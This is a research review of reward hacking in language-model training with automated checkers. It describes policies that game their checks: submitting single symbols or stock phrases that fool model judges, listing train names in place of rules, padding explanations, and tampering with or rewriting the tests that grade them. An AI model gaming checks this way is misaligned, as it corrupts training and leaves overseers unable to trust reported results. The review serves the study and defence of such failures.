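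The training method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The policy writes several answers to one question. A checker extracts the final answer from each, compares it with the answer key, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the checker runs the code against a set of tests. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, popularized the approach together with a training algorithm called GRPO, which converts the rewards $r_i$ in a group of answers into

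$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes an answer more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, but the checker rejects one of the four because of its notation. The three accepted answers get +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, so training discourages the rejected correct answer as much as the wrong ones. If the checker gives all eight answers the same reward, no reward differs from the average and the policy learns nothing from the question.

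### Correct answers that the rules reject

Huang and colleagues first tested the checkers without training anything. They collected several language models' answers to questions from four mathematics datasets, and GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. A checker's *precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of correct answers that it accepts.

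All three rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or higher on mathematics. The table shows their recall on answers from a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. It also includes a fifth dataset, which contains general science questions.

| Rule-based checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
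| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

The paper's headline figure, that rules miss 14% of correct answers, matches the average for Verl, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers can parse mathematical notation and miss about half as many. They still reject answers like 45° when the key has π/4, because they don't take into account that the question asks for an angle.

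Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve harder questions, whose answers are more complex and have more equivalent forms. Successful training can therefore cause an optimization-induced shift towards correct answers that the checker was not written to accept.

Rules can also err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that whether a checker errs by accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones depends on what it checks and who built it. One mathematics checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more, presumably because it tolerates a small relative error. Tests of computer programs often accept wrong code because they try only some of the possible inputs. In one audit of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark,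 an attacker found patches known to be incorrect that still passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. When language models wrote new tests meant to close such gaps, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

### Adding a model judge

To recover the missed answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid checker in which a small language model reviews only the answers that the Hugging Face rules reject. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the DeepscaleR questions. Each run used a different checker but the same algorithm and settings, with no KL penalty. The last column gives the best average score that each policy reached on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.0 before training.

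| Checker | Precision | Recall | Best benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 |
| Rules and an off-the-shelf judge | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 |
| Rules and the same judge after fine-tuning | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 |
| Rules and general-verifier, a judge from another project | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 |

The off-the-shelf judge raised the score by 2.3 points and the training time by 25.7%. The gap did not close with further training, so rejecting correct answers did more than slow the policy's learning. This is plausible if the rules keep rejecting correct answers to the same questions, because the policy then learns little from those questions however often they come up. Still, 2.3 points is a small difference for a comparison of single runs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards raised a related Qwen model's score on one of the same benchmarks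 by 21.4 points.

To improve the judge, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 20,000 judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, its average recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. When used to train a policy, it worked well for about 450 steps. Then the reward surged, while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy's answers fell sharply and the benchmark scores collapsed. The policy had learned to submit either a single symbol or a long run of gibberish, both of which the judge accepted. The score of 55.6 in the table comes from the best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the collapse.

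The same judge failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the policy trained with it reached a best score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone and 60.6 for the hybrid with general-verifier. On the science questions, where the rules perform worst, general-verifier raised the score on a graduate-level test from 41.4 to 45.0. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge scored 35.9, slightly below its score of 36.4 before training.

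The rules in the hybrid don't protect against this kind of hack. They correctly reject gibberish, but every answer they reject goes to the judge, and the hybrid gives a reward if either one accepts. It therefore rewards every wrong answer that the judge accepts, even when the rules correctly rejected it.

### Why a more accurate judge can be easier to hack

The two versions of the judge had almost identical precision and recall within the hybrid, but the policy hacked only one of them. The test set could not have revealed this difference because its answers came from models that were trying to solve the problems, and such models rarely answer with a single symbol. Fluri and colleagues' theorem about reward models with low average error describes this situation.

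Huang and colleagues tested for these errors by giving the judges 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 questions. The fine-tuned judge accepted meaningless symbols 29.5% of the time. If a policy solves a hard question on one attempt in ten, submitting a symbol would earn it about three times as much reward, on average, as trying to solve the question. Training could therefore reinforce symbols on such questions, even though the judge grades nearly every ordinary answer correctly.

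It also matters whether an error is random or repeatable. Let $r^*$ be the correct reward, $\rho^+$ the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. If errors depend on nothing else, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*.$$

Subtracting the group average removes the first term, and the second is the correct reward multiplied by a constant. With 1% false positives and 14% false negatives, the constant is 0.85, which weakens the learning signal without changing its direction. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower the final accuracy when training time is limited. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Planted errors of this kind have delayed or stalled training, or made it collapse.

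A repeatable grading error does the most damage when it applies to many questions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the false positive rate fixed, varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer, and found that hacking increased as more questions shared it. All the questions train the same parameters, so rewarding the wrong answer to one question makes that answer more likely on the others. When the researchers gave each question its own copy of the model, the effect disappeared. A model can submit a meaningless symbol for any question, but a gap in one program's tests usually helps only with that program. This difference may explain why, in another study in Gupta and Joshi's review, faulty programming tests inflated the training reward for 800 steps without changing accuracy on new problems.

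*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which the reward from an imperfect checker rises while correctness falls, even though the checker stays the same. This happens because the policy produces more of the errors that the checker accepts.

### Trivial answers that fool large judges

The problem also affects large judges. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered it when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which was given the correct answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one.

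The researchers then tried ten such responses, some of them only a punctuation mark or a blank space, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. On average, Llama 3 70B wrongly accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These judges are no longer current. Among the Qwen models large enough to judge competently, the smaller ones, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, made fewer of these errors than the larger ones, with 32 and 72 billion.

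Huang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% of the main kinds of worthless answer in their tests. The prompts probably explain most of the difference. Huang and colleagues gave off-the-shelf judges only the answer key and the response, whereas Zhao and colleagues normally included the question as well. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, the same judge's error rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on one mathematics dataset and from 87.6% to 0% on another, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. A judge that receives the question may start solving it and then mistake its own solution for the response.

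Huang's fine-tuned judge received the question and the original did not, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason the policy could hack the fine-tuned version. The original also had a serious flaw, as it accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find this flaw, but the same policy found a similar one in the fine-tuned judge, so chance may have played a part.

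### Judges that give only a verdict

xVerify, one of the judges in Huang's tests, was much harder to fool. It is a *discriminative* judge, which outputs a verdict directly, whereas a *generative* judge writes out its reasoning first. The larger version of xVerify accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in each main category, while the fine-tuned generative judge accepted between 10.6% and 35.0%. In a training run with xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The policy finished with 21.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 15.3% for the best checkpoint trained with rules alone.

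Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why a discriminative judge may be harder to mislead than a generative one. A generative judge writes a chain of text before its verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that text towards acceptance, while a discriminative judge skips this step. The discriminative judge is also trained only to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore irrelevant features of style.

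The evidence for this is still limited, because xVerify also learned from different data and there was only one training run. But Zhao and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of their trivial responses, while a version that another team had fine-tuned on 160,000 yes-or-no verdicts accepted 1.1%. Zhao and colleagues then added 20,000 examples of solutions that stopped after the first sentence, with "no" as the correct verdict. This reduced the rate to 0.1%, but they did not test the new judge against a policy in training.

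### Gaming a purely rule-based checker

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) showed that a policy can also hack a checker without a neural network. In the paper's puzzles, a model receives a description of some trains and a list of which ones go east. It has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker is a logic program that applies the proposed rule to the trains and compares the results with the list. A model can pass by writing "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" and so on, which repeats the list without giving a general rule.

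To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked each answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the second.

| Model | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on 250 hard puzzles | Shortcuts on all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
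| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 nano would have had a success rate of about 77% on the hard puzzles under the original checker, but its true rate was 3%. Some of GPT-5's shortcuts looked like rules but named individual cars instead of properties like colour.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to training with verifiable rewards, since none of the models trained without it took any. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5, and two of the three OLMo models took no shortcuts even though all three had such training. The third, which had more of it, took 13.

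A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, one with the original checker and one with a checker that renamed the trains. With the original checker, the reward and the stricter score rose together until about step 250. The stricter score then levelled off while the reward kept rising, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, there was almost no gap. The original checker had run correctly throughout, but it accepted answers that its designers did not want. They could fix it with another program because they could state the missing requirement, that a rule should not depend on names.

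### Seven faulty checkers and an exact true reward

In most of these experiments, the true score comes from another model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. In this task, access rules allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any previous violations. The features have 124,416 possible combinations. A language model has to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it.

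Suppose a request is blocked because a guest is trying to delete a file. Role and tool are a *sufficient* reason if the decision stays the same whatever the other eight features are, as it does here. They are also a *minimal* reason if neither can be left out. The program finds every minimal reason by checking the combinations of features. An explanation's precision is the share of its named features that belong to some minimal reason. To compute recall, the program finds the share of each minimal reason that the explanation names and takes the largest. The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

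The researchers weakened this reward in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each version. The true reward started at 0.731. The last column shows its final value on new access rules, with two numbers where there were two runs.

| Checker | What is wrong with it | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Doesn't penalize unnecessary features | 0.667, 0.639 |
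| Recall only | Doesn't penalize unnecessary features | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads each feature with a 15% chance | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | A language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |

Arunkumar and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, the first of which is hacking. With the sufficiency and recall-only checkers, the policy padded its explanations with extra features. One late explanation named eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was about 0.55 before penalties, but the sufficiency checker gave it the full score.

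The second outcome is that training stalls. The policy almost always stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps the outcome-only checker gave every answer in a group the same reward, leaving no difference in reward to learn from.

Noise produced the third outcome, a diluted signal. With ten features, a 15% error rate on each affects $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%, of explanations. With 5% noise, the true reward still reached 0.821. These results also depend on the training algorithm. In an earlier version without gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, 15% noise reduced the true reward to 0.083.

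The fourth outcome is no clear harm, and the outdated checker is the most surprising example. In one set of access rules, deleting a single rule changed 10.11% of decisions. Yet policies trained with a rule missing did about as well as those trained with the exact reward. The checker scored one of these policies about 0.31 too low and the other about 0.38 too low. But GRPO compares only explanations of the same decision. If the checker has the decision wrong, it penalizes every explanation that states the right one, and subtracting the group average removes a penalty they all share. When Arunkumar and colleagues compared pairs of explanations, the checker with that rule deleted scored the worse one higher only 4.2% of the time, versus 20.8% for the sufficiency checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* recommends measuring this error rate before training, as does *Before the Model Learns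 the Bug* (2026) for other kinds of checker.

The model judge did no measurable harm either. The researchers had informally expected the policy to hack it, because it initially scored explanations too generously. In this experiment, the policy hacked two programs but not the neural judge, the reverse of what happened in Huang's experiment. But the judge only identified which features an explanation named, and an exact program turned that list into a score. The result also comes from a single short training run with a small policy.

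### What did not replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, hardware and models. The sufficiency checker reduced the true reward in all ten new runs, and in seven of them by more than two standard errors. However, the reductions were smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers registered several possible explanations in advance, including the number of trainable parameters, numerical precision and the amount of training. None accounted for the difference.

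They had also fitted a formula in which, for the same amount of misranking, a checker that scores too generously does 2.3 times as much damage as one that scores too harshly. The new runs gave a ratio of 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. This supports the direction of the effect but leaves its size uncertain. The four outcomes were also less distinct the second time. In one repeat, the policy with the outcome-only checker lost as much true reward as the one with the sufficiency checker.

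One prediction did hold. A weak starting model lost almost no true reward to the sufficiency checker, but it lost 0.087 after more preliminary training had raised its initial true reward from 0.672 to 0.764. A policy apparently has to be fairly competent at the task before it can exploit this checker.

The exact reward also has limits. The program computes its formula without error, but a person chose what the formula counts as a good explanation. On real access rules, the padded explanations scored 0.779, the highest of any model's, even though their precision tied for the lowest. Naming nearly every feature lowers the score very little when a decision involves only a few features in total.

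### Rubrics

Many tasks have no answer key. For medical advice, say, developers often use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for each question, and a model judge decides which criteria a response meets. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes rubric-based training as a standard way to train models on tasks without checkable answers. A rubric combines a symbolic objective, made up of an explicit list and formula, with a learned one, the neural network that fills in the values. Either part can fail, and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

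Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same responses. The researchers counted a judge error whenever the training judge credited a criterion that all three of these models rejected.

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit. With the weak judge, the share of these new credits that were errors rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter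 of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and defines hacking as growth in the bias. This fits the weak judge, whose errors were not random. It credited responses that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or only touched on the right topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, with nearly the same mix of error types.

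Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether training with the strong judge had improved the policy. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's medical responses to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When it judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's responses on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

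The fault here lies mainly in the rubrics' criteria. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A longer response has more chances to meet the inclusion criteria and rarely loses points for an irrelevant or false sentence. The recall-only checker had the same flaw and also led to padding. Even a judge that applied the rubrics perfectly would not fix this, because the rubrics have missing terms, as hand-written rewards can.

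With the better judge, overall quality fell less than half as much as with the weak one. However, models gave all the final verdicts, and each configuration had only one training run. The link between the rubrics' emphasis and the longer responses is a correlation, because nobody retrained the policy with a more balanced list of criteria. Such a list would be difficult to write, since a response can be misleading or irrelevant in far more ways than an author can anticipate. Some systems add criteria during training, but *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that these cover only behaviour the policy has already shown.

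## Whether symbolic objectives fail abruptly and learned ones gradually

Two training runs showed the reverse of the common claim that symbolic objectives fail abruptly and learned ones gradually. A policy trained against Huang's fine-tuned judge, a neural network, improved for about 450 steps and then collapsed. A policy trained against Helff's logic program drifted away from the true score over hundreds of steps. But two runs prove little, and "abrupt" could describe at least three different curves.

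### Three curves

The *error curve* plots the error in the reward against distance from familiar states. The *optimization curve* plots true performance against the amount of optimization, measured in training steps, samples or KL divergence. The *capability curve* plots the true performance of different fully trained agents against a property such as network size or motor speed. An objective can fail gradually on one curve and abruptly on another.

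The crumb-cleaning robot's learned reward gave half a point for each gram removed and half a point for each stroke. Waving the cloth in the air earns half a point too much per stroke, so the error grows linearly with the number of strokes. Scrubbing earns 1 point per second, while waving earns half a point per stroke. The policy that maximizes this reward scrubs and removes a gram per second if the arm can manage only 1.9 waves per second, but waves and removes nothing if the arm can manage 2.1. Capability therefore drops abruptly at 2 waves per second, although the reward function has no jump.

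The share of attempts wasted on waving rises smoothly as optimization of this reward gets stronger. Suppose the arm can wave three times per second, attempts last ten seconds, and the starting policy waves in 1% of attempts and scrubs in the rest. Waving earns 15 points per attempt and scrubbing earns 10. Ideal training under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of waving by $e^{5/\beta}$. As $\beta$ falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5, the share of attempts spent waving rises from 11% to 60% to 99.6%.

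A program's error curve can jump while its optimization curve stays smooth. The rule that gives 10 points for fewer than 50 dark pixels has a jump in its error curve, but a policy with some randomness crosses the threshold in only a share of its attempts, and training can change that share gradually. Averaging also hides jumps. If performance on each of a thousand prompts collapses suddenly but at a different time, the average declines smoothly.

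The common claim that symbolic objectives fail abruptly and learned ones gradually is partly right about how error grows under distribution shift. Thresholds in symbolic objectives make scores jump, while a standard network's output changes continuously with its numerical inputs. But wording doesn't change continuously, and one robot reward model gave the same video its lowest score under one wording of an instruction and its highest under another. The training algorithm receives only the scores, so a policy would learn the same thing from a program and a network that gave every state the same score. The form of an objective can therefore matter only through the errors it tends to produce.

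### Sudden drops from formulas without thresholds

The best-known evidence of sudden failure comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks and trained networks whose parameter counts varied by two to four orders of magnitude. By *phase transition*, they meant a point where a more capable agent switches to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward drops sharply.

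| Task | Fault in the written reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No drop |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commuting time | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Sudden drop |
| COVID restrictions | Penalizes health costs too little | No drop |
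| COVID restrictions | Ignores political cost | Sudden drop |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No drop |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalizes shooting | No drop |
| Insulin dosing | Uses medical risk in place of cost | Drop without a transition |

In the case where the objective was average speed, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. Stopping can give a higher average speed than merging. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that nineteen cars are on the highway at 30 metres per second. If a twentieth merges at 20 and slows the others to 27, the average is 26.65. If it stops, its passengers never arrive, but the average is 28.5.

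This drop comes from a switch between two ways of driving, just as the robot arm switched from scrubbing to waving under a learned reward. It resembles the collapse that people expect from a symbolic objective, but average speed is a continuous function of every car's speed, so the formula has no threshold that would cause a sudden drop.

Riverraid also shows why the curves need separate names. When the reward undervalued smooth movement, using larger networks did not lower the true reward. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer with this reward, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

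It is debatable whether the insulin case is a failure, since a doctor might well prefer the larger networks' treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin, and the researchers took the true objective to be cost to a patient with little money. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, each avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units. The larger networks used more extra insulin than that per visit avoided.

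All nine rewards were formulas, so the study could not show that learned rewards fail differently. Four of the nine caused no drop in performance, despite their faults, as networks grew over the range tested.

### One checker, different models

Recent experiments with language models show the same thing about programs. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained eight models against a test that the models could tamper with, and only two learned to exploit it. The researchers then prepared models with about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which showed tampering. Two of these models found the exploit within 100 steps and went from almost no hacking to peaks of 80–90%. Llama 3.1 8B, prepared the same way, stayed near zero throughout. The reward was the same program each time, so the difference must lie in the models.

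Hacking doesn't have to grow steadily either. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models began by rewriting the tests that graded them, but their own solutions failed the rewritten tests. After about ten steps, they stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems properly. Around step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. The pattern held in five runs of each model. Someone watching only the first 25 steps would have concluded that the hacking was dying out.

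How much a model hacks at the start poorly predicts when hacking takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and defined the *onset* as the first step at which half the answers are hacks. Some policies that hacked more at the beginning reached the onset later. With the same starting policy, the onset also varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. Chance also affected the onset. When the researchers used five runs to estimate the median onset of five others with identical settings, they were off by 23.5% on average. A simulator they fitted to runs of a smaller model was off by only 11.3%, so the onset can be fairly predictable even when hacking takes over quickly.

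### Planting errors in a correct checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested more directly which faults lead to which curve. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly, and then introduced deliberately chosen errors into the program. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 questions per step. With the correct checker, the share of right answers rose from roughly 20% to 90%.

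| Planted error | What happened to the share of right answers |
|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting code | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Plateau |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | Collapse |

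The systematic false negatives did no more than delay training, because they never reward a wrong answer. As long as the checker accepts some version of a right answer, only that version is rewarded, and the model moves towards it. The rule against English is an extreme test, since it rejected nearly every right answer at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that misled the language detector. Both then learned the sums. If a checker instead rejects every right answer to a whole class of questions, the model gets no useful signal on them, and Egashira and colleagues expect a plateau there at best. That may be closer to what happened with Huang's rules, under which the policy lost 2.3 points that further training did not recover.

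When the checker accepted near misses, the false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. All four answers to a question then usually earned the same reward, so learning stopped and the model kept the approximate arithmetic it had already learned.

The two trigger words show why some false positives are worse than others. With "Certainly", the model started its answer with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like Python code and invented the output, in one example giving −33.0534 when the right answer was 79.637. Training had reinforced a whole way of answering, not just the word.

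The researchers measured this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under the correct checker. Suppose one answer in a group of four is right. Its advantage is +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage is then +0.58 if it appears in the right answer and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears in only two wrong ones.

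They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive one tended to produce a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage gradually disappeared, because right answers still earned most of the reward and seldom contained them. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with the right answers, until the checker accepted nearly everything and progress stopped.

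The checker's initial error rate did not predict how well training went. In one test, the researchers halved the band of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This checker made strictly fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided band pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate.

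For example, if the correct answer is 79.637 and the tolerance is 10%, the full band runs from 71.7 to 87.6. A model that calculates imprecisely is safest aiming for the middle, which is the correct answer. If only the upper half of the band, from 79.6 to 87.6, earns the reward, a model that aims for the correct answer loses the reward whenever it falls slightly short. Aiming 5% too high leaves room for error in both directions, so training rewards the model for aiming at a wrong answer.

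This evidence comes from one arithmetic task, with small models and one planted error at a time, whereas real checkers combine several faults. It still counts against the common claim that symbolic objectives fail abruptly and learned ones gradually, because small edits to a single program produced all three curves. The word triggers also count against the claim. The researchers modelled them on judges that accept trivial strings, and a program with this fault, which is typical of networks, could produce the same kind of collapse.

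### Giving a logical rule a continuous score

A symbolic objective can have an error curve without jumps. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for requirements about time, such as that a condition holds always or eventually. Its ordinary semantics makes each requirement true or false, while its *quantitative semantics* gives each a number, the *robustness*, which is positive when the requirement holds and negative when it fails. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes robustness as approximately the signed distance by which the measurements could change before the requirement changes between true and false.

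A condition $f(s) \ge c$ has the score $f(s) - c$. "Not" reverses the sign of a score. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Suppose the requirement for the kitchen table is that the camera image eventually has fewer than 50 dark pixels and that the cup always stays above the table. Over three steps, the image has 200, 90 and 40 dark pixels, and the centre of the cup is 5, 5 and 4 cm above the table.

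- The pixel scores are −150, −40 and 10, so "eventually" gives 10.
- The cup scores are 5, 5 and 4, so "always" gives 4.
- "And" takes the smaller of these, so the whole attempt scores 4.

If the last pixel count were 49, the attempt would score 1, and if it were 51, −1. The original program would have deducted all 10 points for that two-pixel difference. In general, the robustness cannot change by more than the largest change in any measured margin, because taking a minimum or maximum never magnifies a difference.

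*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) proposed such scores for training agents, and *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still builds on them. Because an unfinished attempt has no final score, *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an interval that must contain the eventual score. After two steps at the table, for example, the final score for the pixel part will be at least −40, whatever the arm does next.

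A continuous objective can still be wrong. The example compares pixels with centimetres, so measuring the cup in millimetres would change the score. If the arm leaves its white cloth over the crumbs, the pixel count falls to 0 and the pixel part scores 50, compared with 10 for actually wiping them up. The old threshold gave both outcomes the same reward.

### When a KL penalty fails to help

Learned rewards can produce sudden drops too. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the gap between proxy and true reward as often appearing in a "sharp phase transition", citing as its example Atari work by Ibarz and colleagues in which the reward was a neural network. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes a feedback loop that could speed up such a decline, in which the shift caused by optimization amplifies the reward model's errors.

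The usual defence is to penalize KL divergence from the starting policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this defence can fail completely. The paper writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is an answer's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. The result depends on how often the starting policy produces answers for which $X$ is extreme. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

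If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any target average reward and any positive KL budget, some policy meets the target within the budget. The proof constructs this policy by raising the share of answers that score above a high threshold $T$ to $c/T$, for some constant $c$. Because each of these answers scores more than $T$, the average rises by roughly $c$ or more. The table compares two distributions using $c = 10$.

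| Threshold $T$ | New share of answers above $T$ | KL if the old share was $1/T^3$ (heavy) | KL if the old share was $e^{-T}$ (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The average reward rises by about 15 in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the light-tailed one, whichever threshold we choose. The policy's KL divergence increases by about one nat for each unit of reward gained in the light-tailed case, but in the heavy-tailed case it can be arbitrarily small if the policy hacks the reward more rarely and more extremely.

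Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value $V$ is light-tailed, its average cannot rise much while the KL divergence is close to zero. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the policy does no better than it did at the start. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The result covers language models, where each action adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. It doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value.

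The contrasting theorem does require independence. If $X$ and $V$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without bound. Some apparently milder assumptions are not enough. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a true value between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers that got lucky. However strict the selection, the average true value stays below 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, since the better of the middling answers need less luck. Either way it is finite.)

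The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed. On 16,000 answers from a Llama model, the scores of Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward and add 13 nats of KL divergence. They could not search every sequence, so heavier tails may exist.

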